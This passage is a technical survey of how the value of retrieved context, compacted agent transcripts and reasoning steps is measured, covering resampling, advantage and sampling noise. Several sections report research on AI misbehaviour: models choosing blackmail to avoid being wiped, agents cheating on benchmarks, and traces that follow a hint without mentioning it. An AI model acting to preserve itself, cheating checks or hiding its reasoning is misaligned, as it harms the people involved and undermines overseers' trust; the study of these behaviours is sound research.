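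Averaging makes the problem worse. If a document raises the score by 0.3 on one question and lowers it by 0.3 on another, its average effect is zero, but its average clipped utility is 0.15. Dehghan and McDonald average utility over many queries to compare groups of documents, such as those about popular and obscure topics, so a group that helps and harms equally often would look useful.

The harm can be substantial. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a model answered 35.1% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical dataset. Replacing one document in its context with a conflicting version lowered this to 22.8%, and with an adversarial version to 24.6%. The sample may have been small, since these percentages match 20, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 57.

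Ranking passages by relevance doesn't solve this problem. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and told them to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They scored each passage by the probability that the model would answer anyway. For example, a passage about the birth of Abraham Lincoln's son might lead a model to give the son's birth date as Lincoln's.

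Among irrelevant passages, those that search systems ranked highest were the most distracting on average. Adding a second ranking model made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting, presumably because a passage must closely resemble an answer to get through both stages. Higher-scoring passages also reduced accuracy more when the correct passage was in the prompt. A compressor that keeps whatever looks most relevant may therefore keep the most harmful text.

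### Selecting sentences or writing a summary

Sentence selection avoids the broken grammar that token pruning produces. Typically, a small model turns the question and each sentence into vectors, and the sentences closest to the question are kept until they reach the length limit. An abstractive compressor instead writes a new, shorter text. RECOMP, for example, trains a model to summarize retrieved passages for question answering. A summary can combine facts from several sentences, but it usually doesn't show which sentence each fact came from.

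*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) compares these approaches on 944 questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions. The same 7-billion-parameter model wrote every answer and cited the numbered pieces of text in its prompt. Answer quality is the share of expected answers that appear in the response. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

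| Context | Share of text kept | Answer quality | Citation precision, text in the prompt | Citation precision, source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 100% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Selected sentences | 26% | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 26% | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| RECOMP summary | 8% | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The summary preserved answer quality best of the three compressors. It kept 8% of the text and lost 0.05 in answer quality, while sentence selection lost 0.15 when it kept 11% and 0.19 when it kept 6%. Selecting sentences by similarity to the question evidently discarded many useful ones.

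For one question, the model answered that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a summary with the same number. The citation of the summary counts as correct, but a reader who wants to check the number needs the original passage.

For compressors that keep no record of their sources, Mody searches for the source afterwards. The search first selects the ten source sentences that share the most words with the cited text. A model that predicts whether one text implies another then keeps each sentence that implies the cited text by itself. The search found no source for about three fifths of the RECOMP text, and citations to that text automatically scored zero.

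The 0.12 is therefore not the share of citations that were true. If one source sentence gave the number of state parks and another the number of state forests, a summary sentence with both numbers would fail the search, because neither source sentence implies all of it. LLMLingua-2 only deletes words, so everything in its output comes from the source, yet its citations scored just 0.10. Deletion can change a sentence's meaning, but much of this low score probably comes from the difficulty of matching leftover words to full sentences.

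The same evaluator finds the sources and scores the citations, so its errors can reinforce each other. Mody repeated the scoring on 100 of the ASQA questions with a different evaluator. RECOMP's citation precision was 0.78 when scored against its summaries and 0.13 against the sources the original evaluator found. The second figure was 0.14 when the new evaluator also chose the sources. The gap is therefore not specific to one evaluator, but both tests used the same limited search, and Mody did not compare either evaluator with human judgments.

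The safest conclusion is that a compressor should record where its text came from instead of relying on a later search to infer the source. Sentence selection kept a link to each source, and its citation precision was the same by both measures. However, even a correct link doesn't show that the source influenced the answer.

### Long agent transcripts

Agents work through a task by calling tools and reading the results, and their transcripts eventually outgrow the model's context. Most popular agents then use compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the agent continues from the summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

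*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compared several ways of shortening transcripts on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna was the agent and wrote the summaries. The figures are average success rates over three runs.

| Context | All 168 tasks | 63 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| LLMLingua | 39.5% | 10.1% |
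| LLMLingua-2 | 71.4% | 42.9% |
| Summary | 76.8% | 57.1% |
| Summary without unsourced entries | 82.1% | 65.1% |

Token pruning likely gives poor results partly because agents need some text verbatim. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) notes that a tool's output may contain an argument that the agent must pass to another tool. If pruning removes one token of an account number, for example, the next call can fail.

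Even ordinary summaries increased total token use by 16% compared with keeping the full history, because the agent needed more steps. The test was artificial because Min and Chen set small context limits to force compaction during each task. The full histories peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, which the model could have read without compression.

The last row of the table comes from a filter that deletes a summary entry unless a tool output or the previous summary supports it. Many unsupported entries were plans or interpretations that the summarizing model had added. In one task, the user wanted a copy of a habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summarizing model recorded this as an instruction to leave out meditation, and the agent deleted the line instead of changing the entry to "no".

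In a separate set of runs with ordinary summaries, Min and Chen traced 35 failures to the action that caused each one. In 29 cases, the action followed a summary entry, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted a tool output. An entry that preceded a failure may not have caused it, since one run of the habit-log task succeeded with the same misleading entry.

Entries supported by a source were also only slightly more likely to be correct than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%). Deleting unsupported entries probably works because most of them are redundant. The user's original request stays in the context, so the agent loses little when an entry that restates it is deleted, and it avoids the occasional bad restatement.

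Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured the effect of compaction more directly. They sampled 24 possible next actions at the same point in a task under different versions of the context, and compared each distribution with the one from the full history. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The distance was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary and the recent steps in full, 0.233 when a new summary replaced the recent steps, and 0.289 when those steps were omitted. By this measure, the new summary preserved only about 40% of the recent steps' effect.

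To test whether the new summary made the agent's actions worse, not just different, Min and colleagues also let the agent continue from the same state with and without it. The failure rate of the first action was 11 percentage points higher with the summary.

They then used such comparisons to rank alternative summaries and had a model rewrite the summarization instructions based on the rankings. With the new instructions, MiniMax-M3's success rate on AppWorld rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% for the full history. Measuring the effects of a cut can therefore improve compression even if the system does it only in advance, on a few examples.

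Compaction looks much less harmful on longer tasks with larger contexts. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents research and programming tasks that take hours, and triggered compaction at limits from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The limit made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive. On reproducing research papers, it scored 0.38 at the 160,000-token limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

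The stable scores cover only one outcome, so they are weak evidence that the discarded text had almost no value. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not accessing the internet. Although the summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth dropped about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

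Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent can recover. It can reread its files to see what it has built, but the rules appear only in the first message. The rules are therefore some of the oldest text in the transcript, although they still apply. *StateComp* (2026) likewise warns that age and position alone can't reliably show which parts of an agent's history are safe to compress.

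The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, from which a language model extracted 269 user instructions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues did not measure how these omissions affected the finished work. Dropped rules cannot explain why agents started cheating in the benchmark runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

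## How is the value of a reasoning step measured?

The value of a reasoning step depends on what happens to the text after it, because later steps may repeat the step's result, build on it, or exist only because of it.

### Deleting a step and keeping the rest

The simplest test is to delete one step from a finished trace and have a model read the answer from the remaining text. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) applied this test to four models on MATH-500. Deleting a single step left the answer unchanged more than 90% of the time for every model and difficulty level.

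This result is weaker evidence of wasted reasoning than it seems, because later steps may already contain what the deleted step contributed. In one of the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the model had to find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, but the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, it began converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer of 19. Deleting sentence 13 from the finished trace probably wouldn't change the answer, because later sentences contain the conversion and its result. But when the model wrote new continuations, those that started just after sentence 13 were correct far more often than those that started just before it.

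Deletion shows whether the remaining text is enough to produce the answer, while resampling shows whether the model was likely to reach it. Deletion can also make a step look important when resampling does not. If we delete the only sentence that gives a total and make the model answer immediately, it may fail, even though it would recalculate the total if it could keep writing.

Deletion is the right test for shortening a finished trace, and it is easy to apply to many steps at once. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses deletion rather than substitution because replacement text introduces its own differences, which make the effect of the original steps harder to isolate. But deletion is a poor way to find the steps that led the model to its answer.

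Another method is to interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times per sentence and found that the answers changed most at calculations. The method missed sentence 13, where the model planned to convert the number, because a plan doesn't help a model that has to answer before carrying it out.

### Comparing answers before and after a sentence

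Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. Let p₀(a) be the share of rollouts that end in answer a when they start just before a sentence, and p₁(a) the share when they start just after it. Bogdan and colleagues define resampling importance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

resampling importance = Σₐ p₀(a) · log( p₀(a) / p₁(a) )

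The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is never negative, even when a sentence makes a correct answer less likely. For example, suppose there are only two possible answers and half of the rollouts are correct before a sentence. A sentence that raises this share to 80% and one that lowers it to 20% both have an importance of 0.22.

Changes among wrong answers count too. If the correct answer stays at 50% while two wrong answers go from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, the importance is 0.42, almost twice as much as in the previous example, although accuracy hasn't changed.

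Another weakness is that the model may write nearly the same sentence again. The rollouts from before the sentence then contain its content anyway, and the comparison says little about what would happen without it. Counterfactual importance therefore keeps only the rollouts whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the original:

counterfactual importance = Σₐ p₀(a | different sentence) · log( p₀(a | different sentence) / p₁(a) )

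A separate model turns both sentences into vectors, and the sentences count as different if the vectors' cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the dataset. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps repeating. With exact probabilities, it should underestimate their importance, because rollouts that restate the sentence make the two distributions more alike.

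The filter can leave very little data. If 95 of 100 rollouts restate the sentence, only five remain to estimate a distribution. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten rollouts. This especially affects calculations and restatements of the problem, since the model has few other ways to continue at those points.

Plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations and recalled facts when measured by counterfactual importance, whereas the forced-answer method had ranked calculations first. This is probably because the calculations follow almost automatically once the model has chosen a plan. The result also held for a second model, with 8 billion parameters. All the traces came from the same ten problems, which Bogdan and colleagues chose because the original model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. The ranking may therefore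 differ on problems that a model nearly always solves.

Rollouts can also show how one sentence affects another. The effect is the probability that a later sentence appears in some form after the original sentence, minus the probability that it appears after a different sentence in the original's place. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a sentence containing a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

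### Keeping an idea out of the whole trace

A removed idea can return later in the trace, so *Thought Branches* uses repeated resampling. After each attempt, a program finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the one removed. If the two are similar enough, the model resamples from that point, and the process repeats until the idea is gone or the program reaches a limit. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

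The corresponding measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

counterfactual++ importance = Σₐ p₀(a | idea absent throughout) · log( p₀(a | idea absent throughout) / p₁(a) )

In the main test scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. Ordinary counterfactual importance barely distinguished between the types of sentence.

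Rollouts selected for what they leave out may also be unusual in other ways. A trace with no sentence resembling "threaten to expose the affair" will rarely end in blackmail, so a planning sentence gets a high score almost by definition. The scores for self-preservation are more informative, since a trace can easily omit such statements and still end in blackmail. The low scores show that these sentences had little effect on the decision, but they don't rule out a similar motive that the model never wrote down.

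### Replacing a step with a wrong one

Necessity tests make a stronger change. They replace a step with an incorrect or incompatible one and let the model continue. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt a definition from the study of causality:

necessity of step t = P( wrong answer after replacing step t and rewriting what follows | the original answer was correct )

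If the original trace reliably gives the correct answer, k rollouts are enough for an estimate:

necessity ≈ 1 − (1/k) · Σⱼ V(new trace j)

V is a score for the new trace, and Yu and colleagues have a model check the trace's logic as well as its answer. The new text must not repeat the original step or the steps that followed it. The test therefore measures how hard it is to reach the answer by another route, and it is more demanding than a test that only leaves out one sentence.

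In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this test to ten questions, using final-answer correctness as the score. The average necessity rose from 0.41 to 0.88 after they pruned steps with low necessity scores. They interpret this as evidence of substantial redundancy. But some of the increase is automatic, because deleting low-scoring steps raises the average of those that remain.

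The formula also lacks a fair baseline. It compares the new rollouts with perfect success, but the model might often fail even when it continues from the original step. Suppose the model reaches the correct answer in 60% of rollouts from some point in a hard problem, and replacing a filler sentence there makes no difference. The filler still gets a necessity of 0.40. Much of the average of 0.41 could therefore come from failures that replacing the step didn't cause. Subtracting the failure rate with the original step in place would correct this.

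Yu and colleagues used the test to shorten traces. In one version, the average trace for GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 8.1 steps to 2.3, and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 95.8%. On AIME competition problems, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. This may be because harder problems need more of their steps, or because the method prunes only traces that reach the correct answer, which just 16.7% of the AIME traces did at first.

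It is also unclear how a model will react to text it wouldn't have written. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), editing the text of a step flipped the final answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. Changing only the model's internal representation of the step flipped the answer 11.4 percentage points less often on matched items, so text edits may overstate a step's role. In *Thought Branches*, handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. The results may differ because a model uses a false intermediate result in its next calculation but can ignore a doubt that doesn't fit its reasoning.

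### Advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. Let s be the prompt and all the steps so far, and a the next step. V(s) is the probability of a chosen outcome when the model continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability when it continues after adding a:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The outcome can be a correct answer or the same answer as in the original trace. Du and colleagues mostly use matching the original answer as the outcome, and call the result self-advantage. It shows what led the model to its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

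In one geometry problem, one step, a suggestion to check the setup again, did not change the probability of the final answer. A later step began in almost the same way but pointed to a possible error in the coordinates of one point. It raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

Unlike KL divergence, advantage can be positive or negative and isn't affected by changes among irrelevant answers. The advantages of the steps in a trace also sum to the final probability minus the initial one, because the value after one step is the value before the next and the intermediate terms cancel. For example, if a model's chance of reaching its eventual answer rises from 30% at the start to 100% at the end, the total self-advantage of its steps is 0.70.

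### Necessary steps with no advantage

A step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage. Suppose a model has to evaluate a long expression built from "true", "false", "and" and "or". It needs the value of each part, but it always calculates these values correctly. The probability of a correct answer is then 1 before and after each step, so every step has zero advantage.

Du and colleagues prove how this relates to the effect of taking one step instead of a different one. If the model takes step a with probability π, then V(s) is a weighted average:

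V(s) = π · Q(s, a) + (1 − π) · Q(s, other steps)

Subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives

A(s, a) = (1 − π) · [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, other steps) ]

The term in square brackets is the leave-one-out advantage. When the model is almost certain to take a step, the step's ordinary advantage is close to zero, even if the alternatives would turn out much worse. The next table uses invented probabilities.

| Step | Chance that the model takes it | Success with it | Success with another step | Advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
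|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine calculation | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Unusual insight | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Filler | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Du and colleagues consider the zero correct, because the step made the outcome no more likely than it already was. Advantage is a reasonable measure for finding the turning points of a trace, but pruning by it would be a mistake because the routine calculation and the filler score nearly the same.

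The leave-one-out version separates them but is harder to estimate, because the model would replace the routine calculation only about twice in 100 rollouts. It also requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same, which is why Du and colleagues did not test it. Counterfactual importance also has both problems.

### From training to single tokens

Researchers first used such estimates to train models. A model that solves a problem in 50 steps may get a single reward at the end, so the training method needs a way to assign credit to individual steps. In automatic process supervision, a program instead of a person labels each intermediate step, by sampling continuations from it and checking how many succeed. Du and colleagues note that Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method of this kind, used only eight rollouts per step, generated by a different model from the one that produced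 the steps. One model may easily reach the correct answer from a step where another would usually fail, so the resulting values may not hold for the original model.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, sampled continuations from the model in training. Standard PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network to predict V(s). In tests on mathematics problems, this network was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. VinePPO instead feeds the partial text back to the model, samples K continuations, and averages their rewards R:

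V̂(s) = (1/K) · Σₖ R(continuation k)

The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. Most steps had little or no advantage. VinePPO matched the other methods' best performance in as little as a third of the time, although each round of training usually took longer.

The estimate is unbiased even with K = 1, so errors tend to average out over many steps during training. Explaining a single step requires a precise estimate, which is why Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts.

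The same approach works for single tokens. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, a 2024 study by Bigelow and colleagues, resampled at "fork tokens", where the choice of token can change the answer. The model's probabilities at each position show which tokens it might have chosen instead and how often. Researchers also don't have to judge whether two alternatives mean the same thing, because they are different tokens.

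The formula for advantage can greatly reduce the number of positions to test. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the size of a token's advantage can't exceed 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. A token with a 97% chance of being chosen has an advantage of at most 0.03 in either direction. To find tokens with advantages above 0.1, we can skip every token whose probability was above 0.9, provided the probabilities reflect the sampling settings. A step made entirely of such tokens can still matter, because small uncertainties add up over a long sentence.

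### How many steps change the outcome?

Du and colleagues measured advantages on 180 mathematics problems, 30 from each of six benchmarks. They had Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters write ten responses per problem with thinking mode off, which means without a long reasoning trace before the answer. They split the responses into steps at blank lines and ran 50 rollouts from each step. They also tested the smallest model with thinking mode on, using three of the benchmarks.

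The study counts a step as consequential if it raises or lowers the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. It identifies these steps with changepoint detection, which combines rollouts from neighbouring steps to reduce sampling error. For the smallest model with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set were consequential. With thinking mode on, the share was about 0.5%, but those traces were much longer, and 0.5% of a 300-step trace is still one or two steps.

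Steps below the threshold weren't necessarily useless, since they could be routine but necessary. Almost every response to an AIME problem had at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems were less likely to have one.

In correct responses with thinking mode off, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the steps most often consequential. This partly agrees with Bogdan and colleagues, who also found that expressions of uncertainty mattered. In incorrect responses, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the model often made up a wrong answer in that step.

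The value of self-checking may depend on when it happens. Chen and colleagues studied checks made after a first answer, a part of the response that Du and colleagues excluded. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all formatting errors. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones.

Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of a correct answer through each response. They count it as high when at least 32 of 50 rollouts succeed, which is enough to be confident that it is above one half. The probability stayed high from the first step to the last in 24% of responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. This comparison excludes the roughly 19% of thinking-mode responses that had more than 600 steps. Even if the probability had not stayed high in any of those, the thinking-mode share would still have been about 49%.

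A rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning the model writes afterwards. A high initial value therefore means that the model will probably solve the problem, but it may still need that reasoning to do so. Du and colleagues go too far when they conclude that thinking mode helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". To find out whether the model could already answer correctly at the start, one would have to make it answer without further reasoning.

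### When the prompt already determines the answer

In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking mode on, 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked it whether the writer was in the wrong. They chose stories where online readers had clearly agreed that the writer was. Adding a sentence in which an unnamed expert sided with the writer reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%.

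When the prompt included the expert's opinion, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, so the reasoning could do little to make the eventual answer more likely. The number of consequential steps also fell for the 37 stories where the model had given the same answer as the expert without seeing the opinion. The opinion seems to have settled the outcome early even when it didn't change the answer.

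*Thought Branches* shows that the text of such a trace can still influence the answer. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they selected a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of the trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The longer the copied part was, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

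The two results are compatible because one was measured with the hint in the prompt and the other without it. A hint that stays in the prompt can make the answer nearly certain before the first step, which leaves the steps little to add. Once the hint is removed, it can influence the answer only through the copied text. The gradual increase also shows that counting consequential steps can miss a large combined effect. Twenty steps that each raise the probability by 0.03 would together raise it by 0.60, but none of them would be counted as consequential.

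### The cost of resampling

The thinking-mode responses to AIME problems had a median length of about 300 steps. With 50 rollouts per step, measuring every step in a response of that length takes 15,000 continuations. If each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, the average continuation is half as long as the response, so the model has to generate about 7,500 times as much text as the original response.

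The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study has 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. Measuring every sentence with 100 continuations each would require 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues report speeds of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU. At that speed, the measurement would take about 1.7 hours.

Measuring fewer positions reduces computation. *TPPO* (2026) runs rollouts at a fixed set of points along each response. The difference in value between two points is the sum of the advantages of the tokens between them. This sum doesn't show what each token contributed, or even whether every contribution had the same sign.

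PROVER, a method from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a judge model compare several attempts at a task and pick one segment that may have been decisive. It then samples continuations only from the two ends of that segment. With 50 continuations from each end, this would take 100 in total instead of 15,000, but the method misses any decisive step outside that segment.

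Branching also saves computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes TreePO, which arranges rollouts as a tree so that responses with the same beginning share the computation for it. Comparing the branches at each fork also gives estimates of the value of separate segments. The method suits training, which requires generating many responses anyway.

Researchers can measure the value of a type of step by spreading rollouts over many traces. *Thought Branches* studied how a model decided whether to interview a job applicant, using 500 traces for each combination of résumé and applicant name. The researchers sampled one continuation from each sentence, grouped similar sentences, and averaged the change in the share of "yes" decisions within each group. The average over a large group can be precise even though one continuation reveals almost nothing about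 a particular sentence. Statements that the applicant was overqualified, for example, strongly favoured rejection.

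## How much of a measured effect is noise?

If an outcome has probability p, an estimate of p from N rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.5 and 50 rollouts, this is about 0.07. A step's advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.10. A step that does nothing will therefore appear to change the outcome's probability by 0.1 or more about a third of the time.

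The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.02 takes 1,250 rollouts per point instead of 50. For a trace of 300 steps, that means 375,000 continuations instead of 15,000. Du and colleagues calculate that, with 50 rollouts per point, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change is at least 0.28. Detecting a change of 0.1 with the same probability would take 392 rollouts per point.

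The measured effects of neighbouring steps also share errors, because the same rollouts estimate the value after one step and before the next. If too many of those rollouts succeed by chance, the first step looks better than it is and the second looks worse.

This arithmetic assumes independent rollouts. Using the same random numbers on both sides of a comparison can reduce the number of samples needed, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) cites a proof of this for benchmark comparisons between models. The reduction may be small for individual steps. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that it depends on how similar the two next-token distributions are, and they drift apart once the continuations contain different text.

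### Testing hundreds of steps

If we test 300 steps at the usual 5% significance level and none of them matters, we should still expect about 15 false positives. A standard remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the share of false positives among the flagged steps, but it requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In Du and colleagues' simulations, a corrected test detected fewer than 5% of true jumps of 0.2.

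Steps that pass an uncorrected test also tend to look more important than they are, because a step is more likely to pass when noise inflates its measured effect. To measure this, Du and colleagues randomly split the 50 rollouts at each point into two halves, selected steps using one half and tested them again using the other. Only 10 to 36% of the selected steps passed the second time. In the thinking-mode traces, their effects were about 15% as large in the second half of the rollouts as in the first.

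Du and colleagues' own method, changepoint detection, pools neighbouring steps. It assumes that the probability of the outcome stays constant for a stretch of steps and then jumps:

1. A program divides the trace into flat segments, choosing the division that best fits the rollouts, with a penalty for every extra jump. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that the program finds a false jump in at most 2% of simulated traces that have none.
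2. For each jump, it compares all the rollouts in the segment before with all those in the segment after. A segment of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts, so two such segments give a standard error of 0.02. The program keeps the jump only if there is at least a 95% probability that it exceeds 0.1 in either direction.
3. It discards any jump that it cannot pin to a single step.

In the same split-half test, 97 to 99% of the steps selected this way passed again, but the method misses many smaller effects. It found about half of simulated jumps of 0.15 and three quarters of jumps of 0.2. The shares of consequential steps that Du and colleagues report are therefore probably lower than the true shares of steps with an advantage above 0.1.

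The split-half test checks for sampling error, but it can't show that the segments are flat. When the simulated probability rose gradually over five steps, the method assigned the rise to a single step 81% of the time. Between 4 and 13% of the real traces showed signs of gradual changes in self-advantage, with the highest share in thinking mode.

### Why re-reading a text changes the result

Resampling studies usually save the text of a trace and later feed part of it back to the model as a new prompt. The model then computes the same keys and values as it did while writing the text, except for small differences due to rounding.

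Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, the next number after 256 in this format is 258. If we add 1 to 256, the result rounds back to 256, and the same happens when we add another 1. If we add the two 1s together first and then add 256, we get 258.

A model computes long sums, and the order in which the numbers are added depends on how the server runs the model. The model processes one token at a time when writing but many at once when re-reading a text, so the GPU may use different low-level routines, called kernels, that group the numbers differently. The grouping also depends on which other requests share the batch. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server and found that a 30-billion-parameter model changed its answer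 to 33 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, although it always picked the most probable token. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 16 answers.

Rounding changes a token's probability most when that probability is not close to 0 or 1. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9, because the conversion from logits to probabilities flattens small changes near 0 and 1. This is a problem for measuring single tokens, because a token with a probability close to 1 can't have a large advantage, so the tokens most worth measuring are also the ones with the most noise.

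### Measuring replay noise with three passes

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested how much this matters on GSM8K problems. The experiment used tokens where the model's first choice was less than about 2.7 times as probable as its second. The estimate for each token was the share of correct continuations after the original token minus the share after the best alternative. Matteson measured it in three passes:

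1. The model resumes from the KV cache that it built while writing the original text.
2. The same requests run again, still using the cache.
3. Matteson clears the cache, and the model has to re-read the text.

All three passes use the same random seeds. The first two should agree, and the rate at which they disagree is the replica floor. Any further disagreement in the third pass comes from re-reading, including its effect on how the server batches requests.

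In the table, two estimates disagree if they have different signs, with zero counted as a separate sign. The last two columns compare the sets of tokens that a researcher would select as critical. Overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Model and continuations per side | Disagreement after re-reading | Replica floor | Overlap after re-reading | Overlap between replicas |
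|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 1 without random sampling | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after reinforcement learning, 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4, batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

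With standard kernels, re-reading added 14 to 28 percentage points to a floor of 9 to 23%. These rates exclude tokens whose estimate was zero in all three passes. In the five runs where Matteson recorded cache use, this exclusion left about half of the tested tokens, so the rates for all tested tokens would be roughly half as high. A token could also be counted solely because re-reading gave it a nonzero estimate. When Matteson counted only tokens with a nonzero estimate in the first pass, re-reading added 7 to 21 points.

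Most of the disagreements are also between zero and a nonzero value. If three of four continuations succeed on both sides, the estimate is zero, and one continuation turning out differently moves it to 0.25 or −0.25. Reversals between positive and negative were rare. With four continuations, they made up 3.9% of the Qwen2.5 estimates after re-reading, against a floor of 1.1%. With 16 continuations, both figures were 5.9%.

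The errors also roughly cancel out, so they have little effect on a study that averages over many tokens. In the main run, re-reading shifted the average estimate by −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.006).

Selecting individual tokens is riskier. Matteson selected every token with an estimate of at least 0.5 in either direction, imitating methods that look for critical tokens. For two sets of 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.68 means they share 81, and an overlap of 0.34 means they share only 51. Whenever a token was in one selection but not the other, at least one of its two estimates was no further from the cutoff than one continuation can move an estimate. A small error can change whether a token near the cutoff is selected, and with few continuations, many estimates lie near it.

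Replay noise probably affects accuracy less than the shared random seeds make it seem. When rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the model writes a different continuation, but the new one should represent the model's behaviour about as well as the old one. Re-reading therefore makes an estimate harder to reproduce but not much less accurate. With four continuations on each side and a probability of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.35, however faithfully the server restores the model's state. The exact state matters more when investigating one particular run, especially if the model always picks the most probable token, because there is then no sampling to average over.

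### Batch-invariant kernels

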